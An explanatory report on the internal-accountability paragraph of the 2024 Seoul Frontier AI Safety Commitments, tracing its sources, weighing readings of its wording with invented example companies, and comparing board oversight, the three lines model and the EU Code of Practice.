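# What the Seoul AI Commitments Mean by Internal Accountability

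## The Seoul commitments and their one sentence on internal accountability

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The two countries hosted the summit as the successor to the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK had held at Bletchley Park six months earlier. The companies promised to assess the severe risks their systems pose, set in advance how much risk they would tolerate, organize themselves internally to keep these promises, and be open about all this with governments and the public. The promise about internal organization is a single sentence, paragraph VI.

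### Who signed, and with what force

Sixteen companies signed at the outset. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two from the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute and G42), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. That brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety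 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists this addition as its latest update.

The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no penalties, inspections or regulator to complain to. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the European Union "welcome" the updated AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, but only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, praised the commitments in the UK government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. An earlier pledge gave reason for caution. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites an April 2024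 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

Lawyers call documents of this sort soft law, meaning written norms that are intended to guide behaviour but are not legally binding in themselves. UN declarations and industry codes of practice are familiar examples. Such a norm can still become binding if a legislature later enacts it or two parties write it into a contract. The Seoul text is slightly unusual because governments usually write soft law for others to follow, whereas here the companies made the promises and two governments announced them.

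### What the text contains

The full text is archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents. In the preamble, the companies commit to publishing, before the summit in France, safety frameworks that set out how they manage severe risks from their frontier models. Their approaches to paragraphs I to VIII "may evolve", provided that they disclose the changes and their reasons in public updates. This includes paragraph VI, so a signatory can reorganise its internal arrangements without breaking its commitment, as long as it explains the change and still meets the stated outcome. The preamble ends with eight current best practices that the companies say they will implement, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points) and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

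Outcome 1 covers risk management and takes up most of the document. Signatories will assess risks across a system's life, including before they deploy it (I). They will set thresholds, meaning levels of risk they would consider intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close a system is to them (II). They will explain how they will find and apply mitigations (III), and set out what they will do if a system reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it (IV). They will also keep investing in their ability to do these things (V).

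Outcome 2, on accountability, consists of a one-line heading and paragraph VI.

Outcome 3 is about openness. Under paragraph VII, signatories will report publicly on how they implement paragraphs I to VI, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They will share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they will explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess the company's risks, the adequacy of its safety framework and its adherence to that framework.

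The text closes with definitions and a note on thresholds. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Thresholds may take into account capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the setting of deployment, and it should be possible to tell whether a system has crossed one. Every mention of a model or system in the document refers to frontier AI only, so a signatory that builds none appears to have very little to which paragraphs I to V could apply, and therefore very little to adhere to under paragraph VI.

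### The sentence itself

Paragraph VI reads in full, "Adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V ...".

The commitments do not define accountability, governance frameworks or sufficiency, though they do define "home governments", a phrase few readers would have found unclear. Paragraphs I, II, IV and V each have at least one further sentence that elaborates on the first, but paragraph VI has only one sentence. The UK government's press release does little to clarify it. The release describes the companies as committed to "ensuring accountable governance structures", which is a different duty, because a company could develop a framework and review it every month without ensuring that anyone is accountable.

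Undefined words can make a text ambiguous or vague, and the remedies differ. A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. If a notice at a bus stop reads "old men and women may board first", a woman of twenty may board early only if "old" applies to the men alone. The writer can fix this by saying which reading was intended. A term is vague when it has clear cases and borderline cases, with no sharp line between them. If someone is told to bring a warm coat, a down parka qualifies and a plastic poncho doesn't, but a lined denim jacket is debatable. The person who asked for the coat may have had no exact line in mind, and would have to draw one now. Paragraph VI has both problems. "Sufficient" is vague, and the sentence as a whole can be read more strictly or more leniently depending on how its parts connect.

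### Where the wording came from

When the UK government announced the commitments, it named three predecessors: the agreements made at Bletchley, the voluntary commitments that companies had given the White House, and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The wording of paragraph VI comes closest to the government's own guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The announcement did not name this guide, which the government had published on 27 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit.

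| | White House, July 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Paragraph VI, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements inside the company | None | Internal accountability and governance mechanisms | Governance structures and policies; accountability and governance processes | Internal accountability and governance frameworks |
| Who answers | No one named | Possibly the board (sign-off) and named individuals (key decisions) | No one named | Roles and responsibilities, with no post named |
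| People and means | Empowered trust and safety teams | Separate roles within risk management | Staff training in their duties | Sufficient resources |
| Upkeep of governance | None | Regular updates to government, for example yearly | Regular updates of policies | Continuous review |
| Check on governance | None | External verification, such as independent audits | Self-assessment, with monitoring tools to follow | None in the paragraph |

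The oldest text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has the least on this subject. Seven companies accepted its eight commitments in July of that year. Eight more companies followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). None of the commitments concerns how a company governs itself. The closest is the seventh, whose explanation generally commits the companies to "empowering trust and safety teams". AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out at the time that the commitments lacked any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

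All eight White House commitments reappear in the Seoul preamble's list of best practices, in the same order and often in the same words. The Seoul text keeps the headings but omits the explanations under them, including the phrase about trust and safety teams. The companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but the Seoul text has no end date. Outcome 2 therefore has no real model in the White House commitments.

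A UK government guide published seven months before the Seoul commitments contains similar wording. The first of its nine processes is responsible capability scaling, which means tightening safeguards in step with what a model can do. The last of the seven practices under that process is to "Commit to robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms, alongside external verification". Paragraph VI of the Seoul text repeats "internal accountability and governance" word for word, but has "frameworks" instead of "mechanisms". Since the UK government also co-announced the Seoul text, it seems very likely that the phrase came from the guide, although this remains an inference from the wording.

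The Seoul commitments leave out the substance that the UK government had put under that heading. In its guide's examples, a company has its board sign off the scaling policy, makes named individuals accountable for key decisions, and separates the roles within risk management so that they check one another. A reader could verify whether a company does each of these, but "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" is much harder to verify. The commitments also drop the word "robust".

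The guide lists external verification in the same line as internal accountability. Verification is meant to give outsiders more confidence that companies carry out their policies as intended. The Seoul commitments put internal accountability in paragraph VI and replace external verification with a commitment, in paragraph VIII, to explain how, "if at all", external actors are involved. A signatory with no outside check can therefore satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so.

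The UK government, however, called the older document a "potential menu" and said it was "not suggesting or mandating" any combination of policies. No company had promised to sign off anything at board level. Between October 2023 and May 2024, internal accountability went from a detailed suggestion to a promise without details, most likely because the drafters needed words that sixteen very different companies could sign.

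The other forerunner is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 issued at the end of October 2023. Its preamble encourages organisations to set up internal AI governance structures, including mechanisms for self-assessment. Under Action 5, organisations should develop, implement and disclose governance and risk management policies, with "accountability and governance processes" to deal with risks, and should train staff in their duties. Action 5 also calls for regular policy updates, which looks like the source of "continuously reviewing" in the Seoul text, although the Seoul version is stricter about frequency. The Seoul text leaves out training and self-assessment. It covers disclosure separately, in paragraph VII, and adds exceptions for risk and commercial secrets.

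The G7 also promised to work on monitoring. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 called on the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how organisations voluntarily apply the code. The OECD launched the resulting reporting tool on 7 February 2025, the day the Seoul list grew to twenty, and MLex counted OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google among the signatories that supported it. The Seoul text provides no common reporting form and no body to collect companies' answers.

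### What the Paris and New Delhi summits did with the pledge

The safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, so it would have been a natural place to review the companies' progress. In the closing statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the participants commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and add only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not describe the commitments or say whether anyone had met the deadline. Korea signed the statement, but Britain, which had announced the commitments with Korea, did not, and neither did the United States, as Reuters reported.

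A year later, the governments at the New Delhi summit did not mention Seoul in their declaration of February 2026, which both Britain and the United States endorsed (full text in Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The closest they came was to recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", among several other things, in a passage on secure and trusted AI. The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur in the declaration. CEPA's *AI Summitry*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, contrasts this with their repeated use at Bletchley.

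New Delhi did produce new company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, whose name is easily confused with that of the Seoul commitments. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced them on 19 February 2026, according to PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two promises. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and they will strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Neither promise covers who inside a company makes decisions, checks them or answers for them. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as participants, all of which also signed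 the Seoul commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that delegates had discussed risks, including loss of control, more urgently than ever in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

The later summits neither restated paragraph VI nor replaced it. They could not have cancelled it either, since the promise is the companies' own and has no expiry date. But no one has the standing job of asking about it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that the summits still run on informal governance, agendas set by the host country, and an ad hoc secretariat. Some of the follow-up may come from outside government. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, commits to tracking what participants agreed at each summit, including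 Seoul, and how far they have carried it out.

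## How the sentence is built and what each reading of it obliges

The grammar of paragraph VI allows more than one reading, so anyone tracking whether signatories keep it has to decide what it requires. The main verb is "adhere", and its object is "the commitments outlined in I-V", so signatories are mainly promising to keep the five earlier commitments. Frameworks, roles and resources, which most people would name as the paragraph's subject, are introduced only by the words "including by".

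Without those words and what follows them, paragraph VI would add nothing, since the companies had already said that they "will" do what I to V describe. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists which companies already complied with each paragraph but marks V and VI "Too meta to evaluate". That seems half right for VI. A promise to keep other promises can't be tested separately, but an outsider with access could check whether a company has a governance framework and whether anyone reviews it.

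### Three readings of "including by"

On the *required-parts reading*, adhering includes every listed measure, so a company that lacks one is not adhering. On the *examples reading*, the measures are some of the ways a company might adhere, and it could use others instead. On the *separate-duties reading*, the sentence contains several promises, and those about frameworks, roles and resources bind even a company that already meets I–V.

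Two invented companies illustrate the difference. Alder is a forty-person start-up. Its founder tests every model herself, has set thresholds and explained them, applies mitigations, follows a written procedure when a model comes close to a threshold, and spends more on this work each year. But Alder has no governance framework. Nobody has settled who decides when she is away, and nobody checks her decisions. Birch has a board committee on risk, named decision-makers and a team that reviews these arrangements every quarter. It tested a model in spring, trained it further over the summer and released it without testing again, so it missed that the model had crossed the company's own threshold for help with cyberattacks. Assume that this lapse is serious enough to count as a failure under paragraph II.

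| Reading | Alder: meets I–V, no governance framework | Birch: full framework, missed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Required parts | Fails, because part of adhering is missing | Fails |
| Examples | Keeps paragraph VI | Fails |
| Separate duties | Keeps the duty to adhere, fails the duty to have a framework | Fails the duty to adhere, keeps the duty to have a framework |

Birch fails on every reading, so even an elaborate governance framework never excuses a company from I–V. IBM is a loose real parallel. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that IBM has summarised its AI governance practices without publishing a safety framework for severe risks. The readings differ only on Alder.

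The required-parts reading implies that Alder could meet I–V and yet not adhere to them, which may seem odd. The best defence of this reading is that adhering means keeping to something over time. Alder meets I–V today because one person is diligent, and nothing in the company would ensure that it continued to if she left. The separate-duties reading avoids this oddity and lets Alder truthfully report one outstanding item. Its drawback is that a signatory that builds no frontier AI would still be obliged to have a governance framework, even though it would have little to govern.

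Lawyers have long argued about "including", mostly over whether the list that follows it is complete. They usually conclude that it isn't. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to statutory revision* (2013), the word means that what follows is "illustrative and not exhaustive". In a hate-crime appeal, judges in the DC Courts likewise held that an offence could count even though it was not in the list after "including". Some courts have treated the list as complete, which LawProse's *including but not limited to* calls a result "that no competent drafter could have intended".

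These authorities establish only that a list is open, not that the items on it are optional, although the word "illustrative" seems to favour the examples reading. A Georgia shopping-centre lease with wording close to that of paragraph VI shows the difference. Adams Drafting's *Revisiting “Including”*, by the contract specialist Ken Adams, quotes the landlord's duty to maintain the common areas in good repair, "including but not limited to" maintaining the signs and adequately lighting the parking areas. A landlord who left the parking areas dark could hardly defend that by saying lighting was only an example.

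The Seoul wording differs from the lease in one respect. The word "by" presents the measures as means, which are easier to substitute than parts. Alder is in the position of a gardener who promises to keep a lawn under five centimetres, including by mowing it weekly, and then mows fortnightly in a dry August when the grass never reaches four. Some customers would say that she had kept her word, and others would want their missed visits.

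The rest of the Seoul text supports the stricter reading. It uses "such as" to introduce examples. Paragraph I mentions evaluations "such as by independent third-party evaluators", and paragraph III mentions mitigations "such as modifying system behaviours". It uses "including" for things the drafters plainly expected. Paragraph I asks for risk assessment across the lifecycle, "including before deploying", and a company that assessed its models only after release would not meet it. Adams would urge caution here. The Georgia court gave weight to the fact that one clause of the lease had "including but not limited to" and another only "include", and he dismissed this as "magic-wordery", because drafters mix the two without noticing. The Seoul drafters may have been no more careful, although ordinary speakers also distinguish "such as" from "including".

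Most published descriptions assume that the measures are mandatory. The UK government's press release suggests this with the phrase "ensuring accountable governance structures", and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says the commitments include reviews of internal accountability and governance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from an industry body of frontier developers, is less strict. It makes risk governance one of five core components, but says that safety frameworks "may" list the company's internal compliance measures, where feasible and where other governance documents do not cover them. It also says that other approaches that meet the commitments may emerge. None of these documents argues outright for the examples reading. The case for it rests on the word "by" and on the idea that a company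 that does everything in I–V has delivered what the public cares about.

### What "to do so" refers to

The sentence ends with "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so", and "do so" can be read in two ways. On the wide reading it refers to "adhere", so the resources are for assessing risks, setting thresholds and applying mitigations. On the narrow reading it refers to "developing and continuously reviewing", so the resources are only for writing the governance frameworks and keeping them up to date.

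*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a bulletin that the law firm Freshfields published two days after the announcement, takes the narrow sense. Its list of what each company promised has an item on developing and reviewing the frameworks and "assigning sufficient resources to do so". The item leaves out "adhere", so "do so" can only refer to developing and reviewing them. It also leaves out roles and responsibilities. The firm may have made these cuts to keep a client bulletin short and not because of a considered view, but the narrow sense still comes easily to a professional reader.

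The narrow sense greatly reduces the resource duty. Suppose Birch employs four people to maintain its governance framework, which is plenty, and two evaluators, who can properly test only one in three of the models it releases. Birch has assigned sufficient resources in the narrow sense, but very probably not in the wide sense. If Birch then unknowingly releases a dangerous model, it fails to adhere in either sense. Before that happens, though, only the wide sense gives anyone grounds to object, and an objection is most useful while there is still time to hire more evaluators.

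The narrow sense has some support because "developing and continuously reviewing" stands closer to "do so". Paragraph V also favours it, since that paragraph already contains a promise to "continually invest" and a drafter might not have wanted to repeat it. But V is about advancing a company's *ability* to carry out I–IV, and a company could pay for research into better evaluations while having too few people to run the ones it has. The narrow sense is also circular when applied to roles. Assigning roles is a large part of what a governance framework does, so the company would be assigning roles for writing the document that assigns roles. The Frontier Model Forum describes the governance frameworks as being "for implementing the safety framework", which fits the wide sense better. The wide sense is more natural overall, but the wording does not rule out the narrow one.

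### What the paragraph covers, and how firmly

Paragraph VI covers only paragraphs I–V. The eight best practices in the preamble fall outside it, so a signatory owes no internal accountability under VI for labelling AI-generated audio and video or for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Security for unreleased model weights is an exception, because paragraph III also mentions it. The promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit is in the preamble too, so a company could miss that deadline, with nobody inside responsible for meeting it, without breaching paragraph VI.

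The pledges on openness, VII and VIII, also fall outside VI, so a company can satisfy VI without giving anyone the job of reporting to the public. But VII asks for transparency on the implementation of I–VI, which includes the internal arrangements. Paragraph VIII even refers to the safety framework "as described under I-VI", so the drafters apparently thought internal governance belonged in that document. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) makes the same assumption by naming governance as one of its three core areas, alongside risk identification and assessment and risk mitigation.

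The words "They will" introduce paragraph VI. Computer Weekly reported the commitments as measures that the companies "must take", which is too strong. In British practice "will" is the usual verb for texts that do not bind. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the UK foreign ministry, contrasts "shall" and "obligations" in treaties with "will" and "commitments" in non-binding instruments in the slides *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*. Aust's (2013) textbook table in *Engelsk traktat- og MOU-terminologi* does the same. Both put "undertake" on the treaty side, yet in the Seoul preamble the companies "undertake" to develop their systems responsibly, in accordance with "voluntary commitments". The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, by contrast, recommends "should" or "intend to" and advises against "will", because it may cause confusion about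 what the participants intend. These conventions are for governments, and apply to company promises only by analogy. In any case, the word "voluntary" makes clear that the commitments are not legally binding.

The choice between "will" and "should" still matters within the document, however, because the drafters used both. Signatories "will" assess risks (I), but the assessments "should" consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate. They "will" set thresholds (II), but these "should" be defined with input from trusted actors and "should" come with examples of intolerable situations. Paragraph V is the closest parallel to VI. It states a main duty to keep investing, then adds, "This should include processes to assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations". The drafters could have built VI the same way, with adherence as the duty and governance frameworks as something it "should"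 include. Instead they put the frameworks, roles and resources in the sentence governed by "will". This is probably the best textual argument against the examples reading. Adhering to I–V does not turn every "should" in them into a "will", though, so a signatory that departs from one of those recommendations for a good reason is still adhering to the text.

### Whether a signatory may rewrite its own approach

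The preamble's "may evolve" clause lets the companies change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", provided they publish their reasons. Several people the UK government quoted on the day liked this. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto welcomed the flexibility.

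How much flexibility this gives depends on what "approach" means. If an approach is a company's own way of carrying out a paragraph, Birch may abolish its board committee and give the work to a chief risk officer, provided that it says so and explains why. It may not drop its governance framework, because having one is still part of paragraph VI. But the words in brackets can also mean that the paragraphs themselves are the approaches. In that case Birch could replace the framework with something else if it published its reasons. It would still have to meet Outcome 2, under which organisations "are accountable for safely developing and deploying" their frontier systems, so it could not give up accountability for safety.

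The clause opens with "Given the evolving state of the science", which fits poorly with a change made to save money or move faster. New findings about model capabilities are a good reason to redraw a threshold, but rarely a reason to stop naming the person who decides on a release. But the drafters did not require scientific grounds, set a deadline for the public update, or give anyone a right to object. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' own policies typically include protocols for updating them, which the Seoul clause does not ask for. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines the Seoul commitments together with the White House ones and three companies' own safety policies, rates accountability under them as "failing" and notes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally. That criticism fits the clause well,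 because disclosure is its only safeguard and the company making the change also judges whether its reasons are good enough.

### The strict and the lenient reading

Each of these choices has a more and a less demanding answer, and together they mark the limits of what paragraph VI can mean.

On the **strict reading**, a signatory must meet I–V and have every listed measure in place: governance frameworks that it develops and continuously reviews, assigned roles and responsibilities, and sufficient resources for all the work under I–V. It must have these even if nothing has gone wrong. It may change the form of its arrangements if it gives public reasons, but it may not drop any measure. The strict reading is the same whether a missing measure counts as a failure to adhere or as the breach of a separate duty.

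On the **lenient reading**, a signatory must meet commitments I–V but may choose its own internal means. The listed measures are examples, and the words about resources apply only to maintaining a governance framework, if the signatory has one. The signatory may replace any of the measures if it publicly explains the change and can still say that it is accountable for safe development and deployment.

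## Accountability inside a company and the roles that carry it

The strict and lenient readings differ over which measures a signatory must take, but neither settles what "accountability" means, and the commitments don't define it. A person may count as accountable because she takes her duties seriously, because she publishes what she does, or because somebody can make her explain herself and can dismiss her. A company can easily have one of these kinds of accountability without the others.

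### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch professor of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly enough to test real arrangements against it. He describes a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a minister, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but his definition also fits companies fairly well because he includes the ordinary chain of command, in which middle managers answer to the people above them and question the people below.

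A lifeguard at a swimming pool is responsible for the swimmers because looking after them is her job. She is transparent if she pins her incident log to the noticeboard. She is accountable only if someone, such as the pool manager, can make her explain a gap in the log, judge the explanation, and take her off the rota if it isn't good enough. The manager could also order her to close the deep end, but that would be control without accountability, since she would have nothing to explain.

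Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. His idea of consequences is fairly broad. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can include a veto over the actor's decision. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

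The difference between responsibility and accountability is also hard to translate. Bovens lists French, German, Spanish and Japanese among the languages with no exact equivalent for the English pair. The Seoul commitments have signatories in six countries, and an employee of the French company Mistral AI could easily have translated the Outcome 2 heading for colleagues as a promise to be responsible.

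### No forum in paragraph VI

Outcome 2 contains the first two elements of this definition and very little of the rest. The heading identifies the organisation as a whole as the actor. The companies took on the duty voluntarily, but Bovens accepts self-imposed duties such as voluntary audits. Paragraph VI does not oblige anyone to explain anything, though paragraph VII requires public reporting and more detailed disclosure to "trusted actors" such as home governments. Those governments come closest to being a forum, but the commitments give them no right to ask questions or pass judgement, and attach no consequences to a bad answer.

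In addition, the heading is about a company answering for its conduct, while the sentence beneath it is about arrangements inside the company. Such arrangements can make an evaluator answer to her manager and the manager to the board, but they can't make the company as a whole answer to anyone, because everyone involved belongs to it. A signatory could therefore do everything in paragraph VI and still leave the promise in the heading largely unfulfilled.

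Some outsiders act as forums anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies in six areas, one of them "Governance and Accountability", and its company survey includes sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies. The institute questions companies, judges them and can damage their reputations, but they have no duty to answer and may leave the survey blank.

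In the narrow sense, "internal accountability" should require a forum inside the company. A document that lists people's jobs but names nobody to whom they answer is a governance framework but not an accountability framework. However, Bovens observes that many people, particularly in America, use "accountability" almost interchangeably with "good governance". If the drafters did the same, "accountability and governance frameworks" expresses one idea twice. They probably weren't choosing between the two senses. Only a strict reading of the phrase should therefore require an internal forum.

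### When the chief executive controls the board

An internal forum may have little power over the person who answers to it. At Cedar, an invented company, the chief executive holds 60 per cent of the votes, chairs the board, can replace any director and decides on every release. Under Cedar's governance framework, she reports to the board each quarter on how she has applied the company's thresholds.

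In March she releases a model against the advice of her evaluators, who believe it has crossed the threshold for help with cyberattacks. At the April meeting the directors ask her why, and most of them find her explanation poor. They can tell her so and record it in the minutes, but if they order her to withdraw the model, she can replace them and reverse the order.

Cedar has an actor, a forum, a duty to explain, questions and judgement, but only weak consequences. A director might resign in public, minority shareholders might sue, or customers might leave. All of these depend on the disagreement becoming public, and nothing in Cedar's framework ensures that it will.

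Yet Cedar appears to comply with paragraph VI even on the strict reading. It has a framework, can review it as often as it likes, and has assigned the decision to one person and the job of questioning it to others. The paragraph has no rule about who can overrule whom. An objector would have to argue that consequences don't count if the actor can cancel them, and Cedar could reply that she can't cancel the resignations and lawsuits.

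Meta has a similar distribution of power. Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of its votes. Its directors therefore could not remove him against his will, though they may still question him.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI had nearly the opposite arrangement. A non-profit board controlled the company, its independent directors held no equity, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the board but did not control it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Over the next few days investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving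 the board.

Every element of the definition was present, including the most severe consequence a board can impose, but two of them failed in practice. The board's information was poor, if the directors' complaint was right. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have left it unable to question the release beforehand. The dismissal then failed because the people whose cooperation the company needed would not accept it. The directors had to answer to staff and investors, who demanded reasons, found them weak, and forced most of the directors out. Bovens describes similar chains in politics, where ministers hold civil servants to account and must themselves answer to parliament.

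The directors gave the public very little explanation, and a better-documented case might have kept more of the staff on their side, so the episode does not necessarily show that the board's power was hollow from the start. It is weak evidence about what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous release, but much better evidence that a legal power to dismiss someone may not be enough. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, and not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal, although Toner has said that inaccurate information about safety processes was part of the problem.

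OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments six months later, so paragraph VI did not apply at the time. The company had an internal forum on both 16 and 22 November, and nothing in the paragraph would have distinguished the directors' strong position on the first date from their weak position on the second.

### What internal forums can do

Internal accountability has value despite these two cases. Boards dismiss chief executives fairly often without a staff revolt. Audit committees can refuse to recommend a company's accounts, and boards can cut bonuses or block a project. A veto counts as a consequence in Bovens's sense even if nobody loses a job.

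Internal forums can also act earlier than external ones. A journalist or regulator will often learn of a bad decision only after the model is released, while a committee with access to the evaluations can object beforehand. Accountability normally concerns past conduct, but Bovens points out that people who expect to face questions adjust their behaviour in advance. For example, an evaluator has a reason to write honest notes if she knows that an audit committee will later read them.

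Several signatories have written such forums into their safety frameworks, according to passages METR collected in December 2025. Magic, which builds coding models, promises that a designated employee will report to its board every quarter on how the company is carrying out its policy. At the Korean company Naver, a working group decides which risks to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. This gives the board real power, but when the directors decide on a release they become the actor, and someone else would have to judge how well they decided.

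Other passages in the same collection fit the definition less well. METR finds accountability in all twelve policies it examined, but it counts oversight and disclosure together. In the passage it quotes from Google DeepMind, the company says only that it "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous capability level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public. Sharing that information would be useful transparency.

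### Owning, overseeing, deciding and checking

A forum needs to know whom to question, which is difficult when a decision passes through many people, some of them leave, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member equally, or each person in proportion to their contribution. He thinks the proportional approach is morally the most adequate. It also most needs a record of who was supposed to do what, which the commitment to "assigning roles, responsibilities" in paragraph VI could help provide.

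They cover four jobs that companies often confuse:

- **Owning** a risk means managing it as part of running the activity that creates it. The head of a model's development team typically owns the risk that the model will help attackers.
- **Overseeing** means watching how others manage the risk and challenging them. Specialist risk staff do this day to day, and a board does it from further away.
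- **Deciding** means having the last word on whether to train, release or withdraw a model.
- **Independently checking** means testing whether the whole arrangement works, without having built or run any part of it.

The three lines model, a common way of dividing risk work in large companies, assigns most of this accountability. The people who make and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. A second line of risk and compliance staff supports, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management and reports to the board, which oversees all three. The model has no separate line for the release decision, which executives usually make or refer to the board.

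Birch, the invented company that further trained a model over the summer and released it without retesting, shows what each job adds. The development team, which owned the risk, should have ordered new tests. Risk staff should have noticed that the released model differed from the one tested in spring, and objected. Whoever approved the release should have asked for the date of the last test. An auditor would probably have come too late to stop this release, but could have found that Birch's procedure had no rule for retesting after further training, and told the board before the next release. Birch's governance framework was elaborate, but it may not have had anyone whose job was to check whether releases followed the procedure.

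Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposed adapting this model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he argued for internal audit, the part that these companies most often lack. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go unnoticed, so a board that hears only from management may have a false picture of the risk. Internal auditors could give the board a second account and be a point of contact for whistleblowers. Schuett considers an internal audit function an obvious first step that may not be sufficient. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) likewise includes governance as one of four components of risk management, alongside risk identification, analysis and treatment.

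More lines of defense do not automatically make a company safer, because each group may relax if it expects another to catch mistakes. A company of forty people also cannot staff three separate groups. At Alder, a start-up of that size, the founder does all four jobs herself.

### Measure 8.1 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice divides these jobs much more precisely than paragraph VI does. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding, and signatories can use the Code to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies that don't sign must show this another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach those duties. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety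 and security, and Meta declined to sign.

In Measure 8.1 of that chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories to the Code promise to define responsibilities clearly "across all levels of the organisation". The four kinds of responsibility are oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance means telling the board or a similar body whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The company divides these responsibilities among its board, its executives, its operational teams and, if it has them, its internal and external auditors. The four kinds do not include deciding on a release, which presumably falls to those assigned ownership. Measure 8.2 covers the resources that go with these responsibilities.

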